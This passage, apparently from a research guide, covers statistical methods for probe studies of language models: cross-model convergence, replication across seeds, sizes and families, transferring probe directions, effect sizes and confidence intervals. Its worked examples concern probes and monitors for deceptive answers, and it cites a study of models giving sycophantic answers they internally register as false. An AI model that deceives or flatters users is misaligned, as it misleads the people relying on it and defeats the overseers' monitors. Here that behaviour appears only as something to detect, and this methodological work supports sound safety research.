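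The study's main measure of similarity between two models is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, the researcher finds the ten other inputs with the most similar activations in one model, does the same in the second model, and counts how many appear in both lists. If six do, the overlap for that input is 0.6. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. On captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also had more overlap with vision models.

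Later tests have weakened the claim without settling it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even when the activations are unrelated. Reporting the best of all pairs of layers also inflates the scores of deeper models, which have more pairs to choose from. They corrected for both by shuffling which image went with which caption and repeating the search. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among all inputs at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

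Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used sets of up to a million image-caption pairs instead of the usual 1,024. The link between language ability and overlap weakened greatly, and they describe an overlap of about 1% as "partial coarse agreement, not convergence". Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both critiques. With a million inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer together, so the same measure becomes a stricter test. They also show that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend when applied to the best pair of layers, so convergence in the overall structure remains an open question.

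Most of this debate compares vision models with language models, but a study of internal signals usually has to generalise from one language model to another. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that, on the Wikipedia captions, the overlap in each input's neighbours was around 0.5 between two language models, compared with at most 0.143 between a vision model and a language model. Chance would give about 0.01. Two language models can therefore have much in common, though about half of each input's neighbours differed.

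Even a perfect overlap wouldn't show that two models share a particular signal. For example, a study might use 1,100 prompts, 11 on each of 100 topics, with both honest and deceptive prompts on every topic. If prompts on the same topic are closer to each other than to any other prompt in both models, then every prompt's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten on its topic, and the overlap is 1.0. But the honest and deceptive prompts within each topic could differ along one direction in model A and not differ at all in model B, so a probe for deception would work in A and fail in B. Two models could also share a deception signal but have a low overlap because they organise everything else differently.

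Convergence between models would support the generality of a deception signal only if the signal itself converged. To test this, a researcher could use ordinary text to fit a map between two separately pretrained models, use the map to transfer a deception direction from the first model to the second, and test the direction there on matched honest and deceptive examples. Fitting the map on examples labelled for deception would amount to training a new probe, so it would not test convergence. If the transferred direction distinguishes the examples, steering the second model with it would test whether it has the same effect as in the first. If convergence holds, such transfers should also work better between more capable models.

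The hypothesis gives more reason to expect this for some signals than for others. Paris is in the same place whichever company trains the model, so a signal that tracks the truth of simple facts has a shared source. Whether a model is about to refuse a request depends partly on its developer's policy, and two developers can train similar base models to refuse different things. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* likewise found that similarity depends on the kind of ability. On detailed image descriptions, language models' overlap with a vision model correlated with their scores on a broad knowledge test (0.66) but not significantly with their scores on mathematics problems.

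## Choosing further models, and what replications have found

A researcher who wants to make a claim about more than one model can add models that differ from the first in seed, size, stage of training, post-training or family. Varying each of these tests a different claim.

| What varies | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Architecture, size and training data | Whether the signal depends on the luck of one training run |
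| Size | Developer and usually most of the data | Whether the signal grows, fades or moves with scale |
| Pretraining stage | The training run | When the signal becomes readable |
| Post-training | The pretrained weights | Whether training as an assistant creates, changes or removes the signal |
| Family | Very little | Whether models from other developers carry it |

Ten training runs of one model with different random seeds are a good sample for a claim about that model's training procedure, but a poor one for a claim about language models in general. For a claim about chat models with about eight billion parameters, one model from each of five developers is a better choice than five sizes of model from one developer.

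The choice also affects how many labels the study needs. One set of true-or-false labels for statements works for every model, but the researcher has to collect refusal labels again for each model, because models can differ in which requests they refuse.

### Different seeds

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different seeds so that other researchers could distinguish the effects of BERT's training procedure from quirks of the one released model. On most language tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat all of them on one test and did worse on another. Small differences in training may also have contributed to these two exceptions, because the team could not reproduce the original exactly.

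They also introduced the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which accounts for both sources of error. It draws a random set of seeds with replacement, separately draws a random set of test examples, and averages the scores of those seeds on those examples. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. When researchers apply an intervention such as fine-tuning to each of the 25 models, the method resamples the before and after versions together, so differences between seeds largely cancel. With few seeds, the method underestimates the error. For five seeds, the part of the standard error that comes from seeds is about 11% too small on average, because resampling five values understates their variance by a fifth.

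van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They added nine new seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes 50 training runs with the originals. Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, improved at similar points in training across seeds.

Individual answers were much less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that models trained from two seeds give the same answer to about 62% of questions. A probe that predicts a model's mistakes therefore needs new labels even when only the seed changes.

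Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher who picked one of those ten at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier. With only ten runs, the results are compatible with a true outlier rate from about 3% to 56%. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and which examples are in each training batch, so the study can't separate their effects. The models are also far smaller than those in most safety research. van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten seven-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but its developers have not released it.

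Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in models of four of these sizes, with nine seeds per size. He measured each head's attention to the previous token in ten English stories, recorded each model's highest value at each of 16 checkpoints, and correlated these curves between models. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads appeared in every model after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens.

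These correlations make the models look more alike than they are, because any two curves that stay low and then rise will correlate strongly. Suppose one model's values at five checkpoints are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another's are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their correlation is 0.995, although the second model's peak is a third lower. In Trott's data, larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

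The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. If probe signals vary in the same way, a layer chosen in one model may be a poor choice for another, even when the two differ only in seed. A replication should therefore keep the same rule for choosing a layer and apply it separately to each model.

### Size and stage of pretraining

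In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models represent ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they compared the distance between a model's two activations for the word with human ratings of how closely the meanings were related. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the model with 14 million parameters, 52% in the one with 410 million, and 60% in the one with 6.9 billion. Increasing model size beyond 410 million parameters brought little improvement.

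The attention heads involved also differed. In the smallest model, the heads that attended to the clarifying word often stopped doing so when Rivière and Trott moved it or changed its part of speech. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads kept attending to it. A study of the smallest model alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of the larger one. However, Rivière and Trott used other seeds only for the smallest model, and only to repeat the analysis of development during training, so some of the difference between the two sizes may come from the particular training runs.

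Pretraining checkpoints help show when a signal appears. In the experiments by van der Wal and colleagues, most probes improved rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000 and changed little afterwards. But checkpoints are a poor way to increase the number of models, since each one starts from the weights of the one before.

### Before and after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Laubrock compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that a probe may still work after post-training at one position in the prompt but fail at another.

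He trained probes to tell human from AI-written text on one version of each model and tested them on the other. At the tokens of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 in $d'$, the rescaled AUROC on which chance is 0. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes at the text tokens were almost perfect, so a slight deterioration in them would not have shown. But on the short chat messages, where these probes had room to get worse, the largest loss in any model was still only 0.16. Teams that reuse a probe after post-training should therefore be most cautious with probes that read the last token.

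Post-training can also reverse the direction of a signal. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, and tested them on negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes ranked true and false negated statements in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave +0.69 and +3.05. Researchers who tested only the base models would have concluded that the truth direction ignores negation, the opposite of what the fine-tuned models suggest.

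The models' own answers about negated statements improved after supervised fine-tuning too, but the change arose in different places in each model. To locate it, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens in layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, and most of the change was at the tokens after the statement. As with Trott's attention heads, function was more consistent across models than location.

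For authorship, post-training made the answers worse on average. The mean change in $d'$ was −0.34, with an interval from −0.56 to −0.11, based on one average for each of six model families. But two of the six are different sizes of Gemma 3 and two are different generations of OLMo, so the models come from only four developers. Averaging within developers gives changes of −0.53, −0.45, −0.36 and −0.08. Their mean is −0.35, with an interval from about −0.66 to −0.04, which is wider but still excludes zero.

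### Different families

Comparing one model from each of several families can show whether a signal recurs, but not why the models differ. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) compared three types of transformer on grid puzzles, using one pretrained model of each. They point out that the models also differ in pretraining, tokenisation and capacity, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. For example, one model has about 14.3 billion parameters in total and another has 1.7 billion. The study includes more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs, but only one model of each type on which to base a claim about architectures.

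Adding more models of each type helps only if the models' other differences don't vary with type in the same way. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (*Holmes*, 2024) trained probes on 59 models and 208 datasets of linguistic properties. Scores depended on model size, architecture and instruction tuning. Encoders, which can use the words on both sides of each token, generally outperformed decoders, which can use only the preceding words. Even decoders with 70 billion parameters represented words less consistently than encoders with 110 million.

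Waldis and colleagues probed only the last layer, which in a decoder may be specialised for predicting the next token. Rivière and Trott found, for instance, that the best layer for ambiguous words in the smallest Pythia was layer 3 of 6. Encoders and decoders also tend to differ in training data and objectives. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train both types on the same data, which is expensive for large models.

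*Holmes* also reviewed 274 earlier probing studies. They covered 161 models and 289 tasks, but only three models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks. BERT alone had been probed on 72% of the tasks. Even hundreds of studies can therefore provide little evidence about how signals vary between models.

### Carrying a probe over through a map

Another approach is to find a direction in one model, the source, and translate it for use in another, the target. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. That gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they:

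1. ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and saved the activations;
2. fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's;
3. averaged the source's activations for each class of labelled examples, using the map to convert them into the target's coordinates;
4. took the difference between the averages as a direction for the target.

One direction separated positive from negative film reviews. Another ranked the possible answers to a question by how likely they were to be correct. To measure how well the second one transferred, Armstrong and colleagues calculated its *recovery*:

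$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the model's accuracy without any direction, $E_{\text{native}}$ is its accuracy with a direction built from its own labelled activations, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ is its accuracy with the translated direction. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52% without a direction and 78% with its own. A carried direction that scored 75% would have a recovery of 23/26, or 88%. A negative recovery means the model was less accurate with the carried direction than without any.

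| Data used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General questions, with a random source direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The targets' own sentiment directions averaged 89.5%, and with suitable data the carried directions did equally well. Random directions carried through the general map failed, so the map does not make just any direction useful. However, none of the controls rules out shared surface cues. For example, a carried sentiment direction could work only because both models represent the word "awful".

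Transfer failed when the map's training data did not vary along the direction being transferred. The map is a ridge regression, whose penalty $\lambda$ shrinks directions along which the training data vary little. If the training activations have a total squared variation of $v$ along a principal direction, the map keeps a share $v/(v+\lambda)$ of that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 90% when $v$ is 9 but only 9% when $v$ is 0.1. The general data included 600 ARC questions, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction applies to a question followed by an answer. Training data may therefore cover a topic but lack the variation needed for transfer.

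Successful transfer is also different from finding the same signal independently. A good map predicts the target's activations for each example, so the difference between its predicted class averages should be close to the target's real difference of means. The labels come from the source, and the same examples define the direction in both models. An independent replication would build and test a probe from the second model's own activations, preferably with new examples, and would count the models where this fails. On ARC, two of the 11 models did not improve by at least five points over their unaided performance when using their own directions, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded them as targets when calculating recovery. The 88% therefore measures how well the direction transfers to models where a native one works, not how many models have a native direction that works.

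The number of pairs can also make the results look more precise than they are. Each model appears in many of the 110 pairs, so one unusual model affects many results. For ARC recovery with the general map, resampling pairs gives an interval from 2% to 30%, which suggests that some of the direction transfers, but resampling models gives −23% to 46%, which includes zero. Armstrong and colleagues rightly use the wider intervals throughout.

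Carrying a direction over from one model to another can still save work when labels are scarce. A sentiment direction carried through a map that included ten unlabelled reviews was 3.6 points less accurate than the target model's full direction, while one built in the target from ten labelled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. But with labels for 200 ARC questions, a direction built in the target did better than the carried one.

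### Dividing the examples among models

Suppose a researcher can run 1,000 test examples and wants to estimate a probe's average AUROC over a population of models. Suppose also that the true AUROC varies between models with a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.06$, and that testing one model on all 1,000 examples gives a standard error of 0.015 for that model. That standard error is about what the Hanley-McNeil formula gives for an AUROC of 0.75 with 500 examples per class.

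With $k$ independently chosen models and $N$ examples divided equally among them, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance contributed by a single example, here 0.015² × 1,000 = 0.225. One model gives √(0.0036 + 0.000225), or about 0.062. Five models with 200 examples each give √(0.00072 + 0.000225), or about 0.031.

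| Models | Examples per model | Total examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.024 |

Collecting ten times as many examples from one model barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 over five models halves it. But the result for each model is then less precise, with its standard error rising from 0.015 to 0.034. If only one model matters, all the examples should come from that model.

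The assumed 0.06 is plausible but could easily be wrong. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, the accuracy of the 11 models' own sentiment directions had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. Without the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it would have been 4.5 points. A researcher should repeat the calculation with other values, such as 0.03 and 0.10.

The formula also assumes that each model gets different examples. If the labels describe the text and not the model's behaviour, she can run all 1,000 examples through all five models with little extra work. Examples that are hard for one model will often be hard for another, so the models' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.029 if every model gets all 1,000 examples, and 0.037 if every model gets the same 200.

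When each model needs its own labels, the best balance between the number of models and the number of examples per model depends on how much of the budget each added model uses. If adding a model uses as much as $c$ labelled examples, the most efficient number of examples per model is $(\sigma/\tau)\sqrt{c}$. With the values above, this is about 79 examples if a model uses as much as 100 labelled examples, and 250 if it uses as much as 1,000. These counts cover only test examples, and each model's probe also needs its own training data.

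### Mixed-effects models

Researchers often analyse several language models together with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that treats some differences as random draws from a population. In its simplest form, the result for example $i$ in language model $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + e_{ij}$$

The overall average $\mu$ is a *fixed effect*. The *random effect* $u_j$ is the amount by which model $j$ differs from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation between examples. The regression estimates the standard deviation of the random effects, which is the $\tau$ used in the budget calculation. A researcher can add fixed effects, such as model size, and further random effects for scenarios or datasets.

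The method also improves individual models' estimates by pulling unusual ones towards the average. Suppose the average AUROC is 0.80 and one model scores 0.70 on 200 examples. With the values above, differences between models account for 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.001125), or 76%, of the variance in such scores. The model's estimate therefore moves from 0.70 to 0.80 − 0.76 × 0.10, or about 0.72.

With only three to five language models, $\tau$ is hard to estimate, just as the spread over a few datasets is. Among three models, an observed standard deviation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.38. If the true value is 0.06 and each model has 200 examples, the estimate is zero about 21% of the time with three models and 8% with five. The analysis then treats all the examples as if they came from one model. For three models, this gives a standard error of about 0.019, when the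 correct value is about 0.040.

Laubrock shows how much the choice of test can matter. A t-test on the six family averages gave a p-value of 0.012 for the effect of post-training. A mixed-effects model with random effects for the family and the collection of texts gave almost the same estimate but a p-value of 0.003, which he considers too optimistic because its test uses 17 degrees of freedom when there are only six families. When he extended the analysis to three prompts and added random effects for the prompt, the p-value was 0.11, with only two degrees of freedom. He regards that test as uninformative because three prompts and three collections of texts are too few.

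Testing more models doesn't always solve the problem. Trott fitted mixed-effects models to 36 Pythia models and found that larger ones develop previous-token attention earlier (p < 0.001). But the 36 models come in only four sizes, each with its own depth and width. If one of those designs favours early development, all nine of its seeds will develop early. The evidence for a trend with size therefore depends more on the number of sizes than on the number of models.

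With three to five models, a researcher can calculate one score per model and use a t interval with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For five models and a standard error of 0.031, that interval is ±0.085, compared with ±0.06 if she treated $\tau$ as known. A Bayesian analysis can narrow the interval by using the variation between models in earlier studies, but the result then depends on how similar those studies are. She can also treat the models as fixed and limit the claim to the ones she tested, which requires no estimate of $\tau$.

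## Reporting effect sizes and their uncertainty

The main result of a probe study should be the probe's gain over the baseline that best matches the claim, with an uncertainty interval for the gain itself, because the probe's score alone is seldom the effect a reader needs. Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and a text classifier trained on the same examples has 0.76. Reading the activations added 0.04, but a paper that compares the probe only with chance (0.50) would report a gain of 0.30.

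Readers can judge a gain in AUROC more easily if the paper also reports how many more deceptive answers the better method catches. For example, if scores are bell-shaped and each method is set to flag 5% of honest answers, an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to catching about 26 of every 100 deceptive answers, and 0.80 to about 32.

### AUROC, d-prime and standardised differences

The standardised difference, $d$, is the difference between the class means divided by the standard deviation within the classes. Laubrock's $d'$ comes from the AUROC instead. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the two are equal, and

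$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| $d$ or $d'$ | AUROC | Positives caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

AUROC makes large differences between very good probes look small. An increase from 0.983 to 0.998 reduces the positives missed at 1% false alarms from 25% to 5%, and raises $d'$ by a full point. But a change in $d'$ is hard to interpret without its starting point. Laubrock's average change of −0.34 would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.73, but one of 0.998 only to 0.996. At a perfect AUROC, $d'$ is infinite. For most studies AUROC is the better main measure, with $d'$ reported beside it when several scores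 are close to 1.

Unlike the other two, the standardised difference depends on the scores themselves, not only on their order. Suppose three honest prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three deceptive ones score 4, 5 and 6. The AUROC is 1 and $d$ is 3. If the last deceptive prompt scores 60 instead of 6, the AUROC is still 1, but $d$ falls to 0.93 because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. Converting a probe's scores to probabilities can also change $d$, but the AUROC stays the same.

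With paired examples, researchers can report a larger effect size by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If $d$ is 0.5 and the scores within a pair correlate at 0.9, that standard deviation is only 0.45 times that of the individual scores, so the effect size rises to 1.12. The deceptive answer scores higher than its honest partner in 87% of pairs, although the AUROC is 0.64. Both numbers are correct, but the AUROC is the relevant one because a monitor in use scores single answers, not pairs.

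### Large Z-scores and small gains

A *Z-score* is the distance between a result and its expected value under the null hypothesis, in standard errors. It grows with the sample size even if the effect stays the same. For a probe that is right on 51% of $n$ balanced, independent examples, the Z-score is $0.01/(0.5/\sqrt{n})$, or $0.02\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.2 for 100 examples, 2 for 10,000 and 20 for a million. A Z-score of 20 all but rules out chance as the explanation, but the probe is still wrong on 49% of the examples.

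A small difference from the baseline can also produce a large Z-score when the baseline has very little spread. If random-weight networks average 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.002, an AUROC of 0.52 has a Z-score of 10.

Ratios to chance also need care when models differ in size. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared the attention heads that respond most to sycophancy with those that respond most to false statements, taking roughly the top $\sqrt{N}$ of each model's $N$ heads for each task. Two random selections of that size share about one head, whatever $N$ is, so the ratio can go higher in models with more heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists shared 13 of 15 heads (87%), or 12 times chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, they shared 57 of 72 (79%), or 56 times chance. The ratio is almost five times as large in the bigger model, even though the share of heads in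 common is smaller. Pandey points out this inflation and reports the share as well.

### Choosing the interval

The right interval depends on the kind of result and on how the examples relate to each other.

| Result | Interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or another share | Wilson or exact | The exact interval is wider than necessary |
| AUROC | Hanley-McNeil, or a bootstrap that resamples each class | Both fail near a perfect score |
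| Gain over a baseline on the same examples | Bootstrap of the difference, with the same resampled examples for both methods | Leaves out variation from training |
| Any of these with related examples | Bootstrap of whole groups | Too narrow with few groups |
| Cross-validated score | The corrected interval of Bates and colleagues | Needs many more fits |

The usual interval for a share, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent results approximately bell-shaped. With 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 0.85 to an impossible 1.05. With 20 out of 20, it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. Writing $z$ for 1.96, it is

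$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval is 0.76 to 0.99 for 19 out of 20, and 0.84 to 1 for 20 out of 20. The exact interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count, starts at 0.83 for 20 out of 20.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using the normal approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to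 the intended rate even in small samples.

The average of 92.5% combines mild and severe failures. At a true accuracy of 50%, the normal interval on 100 questions contains the truth 94.3% of the time. At 98%, it does so only 87% of the time, because 13% of such tests contain no errors and produce an interval with no width. For 80 correct out of 100, the normal interval is 0.72 to 0.88 and Wilson's is 0.71 to 0.87, so the choice hardly matters. But Wilson's takes no more work, so there is little reason to prefer the normal interval.

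Bowyer and colleagues found larger problems when questions came in groups or when two models answered the same questions. For grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. That model had an advantage because it used the same distributions that had generated the data. When the true accuracies did not match the assumed distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation. They did not test AUROC.

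Ignoring groups usually distorts 95% intervals far more than using the normal approximation does. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small language model 100 mathematics problems at a time, drawn from 10 to 100 templates, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. The second column below shows how much the model's success rate varied between draws. The last two columns show how often 95% intervals contained the true value.

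| Templates × variants | Standard deviation (points) | Problems treated as independent | Whole templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the interval that ignored templates missed the true value about half the time. Its width was about 13.5 points in every row, although the real variation more than tripled. Resampling templates corrected most of the error, but ten templates were too few to correct all of it. Qiu's second test used programming tasks from one to eight software projects. Coverage from resampling projects fell from 91% with eight projects to 53% with two and zero with one. Data from a single project contain no information about how much projects differ, and resampling always returns that same project.

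With very few groups, a researcher can estimate the correlation within groups from earlier data. Qiu used 15 other questions to estimate a correlation of 0.74 between variants of a template. With ten variants per template, the interval must then be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times as wide as one that treats the variants as independent. This raised a standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2, and the widened intervals contained the true value 93 to 98% of the time. For the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage fell to 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Like that probability, an AUROC isn't a simple average of separate results, so a researcher should check the method on simulated data before using it to widen an AUROC's interval.

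### Keeping the probe fixed or refitting it

A bootstrap can measure two kinds of uncertainty in a probe's score. In the simpler version, the researcher keeps one trained probe and resamples only the test examples. The interval applies to that probe, which is what a company needs if it plans to deploy the probe unchanged.

A paper often makes a broader claim, such as that 100 training examples are enough to detect deception. Another set of 100 would have produced a different probe, perhaps at a different layer, and the fixed-probe interval leaves that out. To include it, the researcher:

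1. draws training scenarios with replacement, keeping all the examples from a scenario together;
2. chooses the layer and penalty again and fits a new probe;
3. scores it on the untouched test set;
4. repeats this a few hundred times and takes the standard deviation of the scores.

If resampling the test examples gives a standard error of 0.03 and refitting the probe gives a standard deviation of 0.04, the combined standard error is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. An AUROC of 0.80 then has a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.90 for the fitting procedure, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for the single fitted probe. A claim that the probe outperforms a text classifier requires refitting both on the same resamples.

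Each resample contains about 63% of the distinct scenarios, because some appear more than once. The refitted probes therefore tend to be slightly worse than the original, so the researcher should use the spread of their scores but not their average. She must also keep all copies of a scenario in the same fold while choosing the layer and penalty.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

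Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.60 and many research teams each test it on 25 examples per class. If there were no signal, the AUROC would have a standard error of 0.082. A team therefore needs a score of at least 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.082 = 0.66 for a significant result, which is higher than the true AUROC. About 22% of the teams will reach that threshold. Their scores will average about 0.71, so the apparent gain over chance is 0.21 when the true gain is 0.10.

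| Examples per class | AUROC needed for significance | Power | Average significant AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 22% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 40% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 94% | 0.60 |

The exaggeration appears only when readers see the significant results without the others. The average over all the teams is still 0.60, and no team has made an error in its analysis. The exaggeration also misleads anyone who plans a replication. If the true AUROC were 0.71, another test with 25 examples per class would be significant about 75% of the time, but the real figure is still 22%. A failed replication would seem to contradict the original result, although failure was the likely outcome.

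Stricter cut-offs make the exaggeration worse. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 layers, a team would need a score of 0.75. Only 3% of teams would reach it, and their scores would average 0.78, a gain nearly three times the true one. The correction is still necessary to limit false positives, but teams should estimate the effect from new examples.

Neuroimaging has a well-documented case of this problem. Brain-wide association studies correlate differences between people's brains with differences in their abilities or mental health. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) combined three datasets totaling about 50,000 people and drew smaller samples from them to imitate separate studies. In strictly cleaned data from 3,928 people, the typical correlation between one brain measure and one trait was 0.01.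 The largest correlation that replicated was 0.16, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59 for two classes of equal size.

The typical neuroimaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that at that size, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation was ±0.52, so two samples from the same population could support opposite conclusions. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size. With fewer than 500, only about 5% of correlations replicated. Stricter significance cut-offs lowered the replication rate because they selected the most exaggerated results.

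The findings of Marek and colleagues don't necessarily mean that probing studies need thousands of examples. Many probes have far larger effects than a correlation of 0.16, and a probe combines thousands of features, whereas most of the analyses by Marek and colleagues tested one brain measure at a time. They found that methods combining many measures were more robust. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) go further in their reply, *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*. In language models, the closest parallel to testing one brain measure at a time is searching through thousands of single neurons or features for the one that best predicts deception.

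### What cross-validation can correct

Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, tested whether cross-validation exposes inflated effects. They related body mass index to grey matter in 3,401 brain scans. At the location with the strongest relation, body mass index explained 3.6% of the variance. In samples of 25, the ordinary estimate averaged 9.1% at that location and 5.6% at a location with essentially no relation.

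This inflation arises even when researchers don't select significant results. A regression fitted to 25 people will explain some of their variance by chance, and the estimate can't fall below zero to compensate. When Goltermann and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, the estimate could be negative, because a bad fit could predict the held-out people worse than using no predictor. In small samples, most of the estimates were negative. They became reliably positive at 100 people for the strongest relation and at 400 for one that explained 0.5% of the variance, but never for the location with no relation.

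Cross-validation revealed the inflated estimates but didn't provide the correct ones. In samples of 25, Goltermann and colleagues could barely distinguish the strongest relation from no relation. A few small samples also gave very high estimates that held up in cross-validation by luck.

Probing studies normally score held-out examples, so this remedy helps them less. In the case with 25 examples per class, the significant AUROCs would still average 0.71 even if every team cross-validated perfectly. The only ways to remove that exaggeration are to publish the nonsignificant results too or to measure the effect again on new examples. A researcher who tests eight signals and finds two significant should report all eight estimates.

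### Claims of no difference

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two things are equal, and so are overlapping confidence intervals. With 25 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.85 has an interval of 0.74 to 0.96, and an AUROC of 0.70 has an interval of 0.55 to 0.85. These intervals overlap even though the difference between the AUROCs is large.

To support a claim of no difference, the researcher decides in advance on an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference in either direction that wouldn't matter in practice. She then calculates a confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Researchers usually use a 90% interval because this amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

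Pandey set a margin of ±0.05 AUROC before testing whether training against sycophancy changes a model's internal signal of falsehood. The training reduced sycophantic answers from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B-IT. He took probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested them on true and false statements. Their AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with randomly shuffled preferences changed the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

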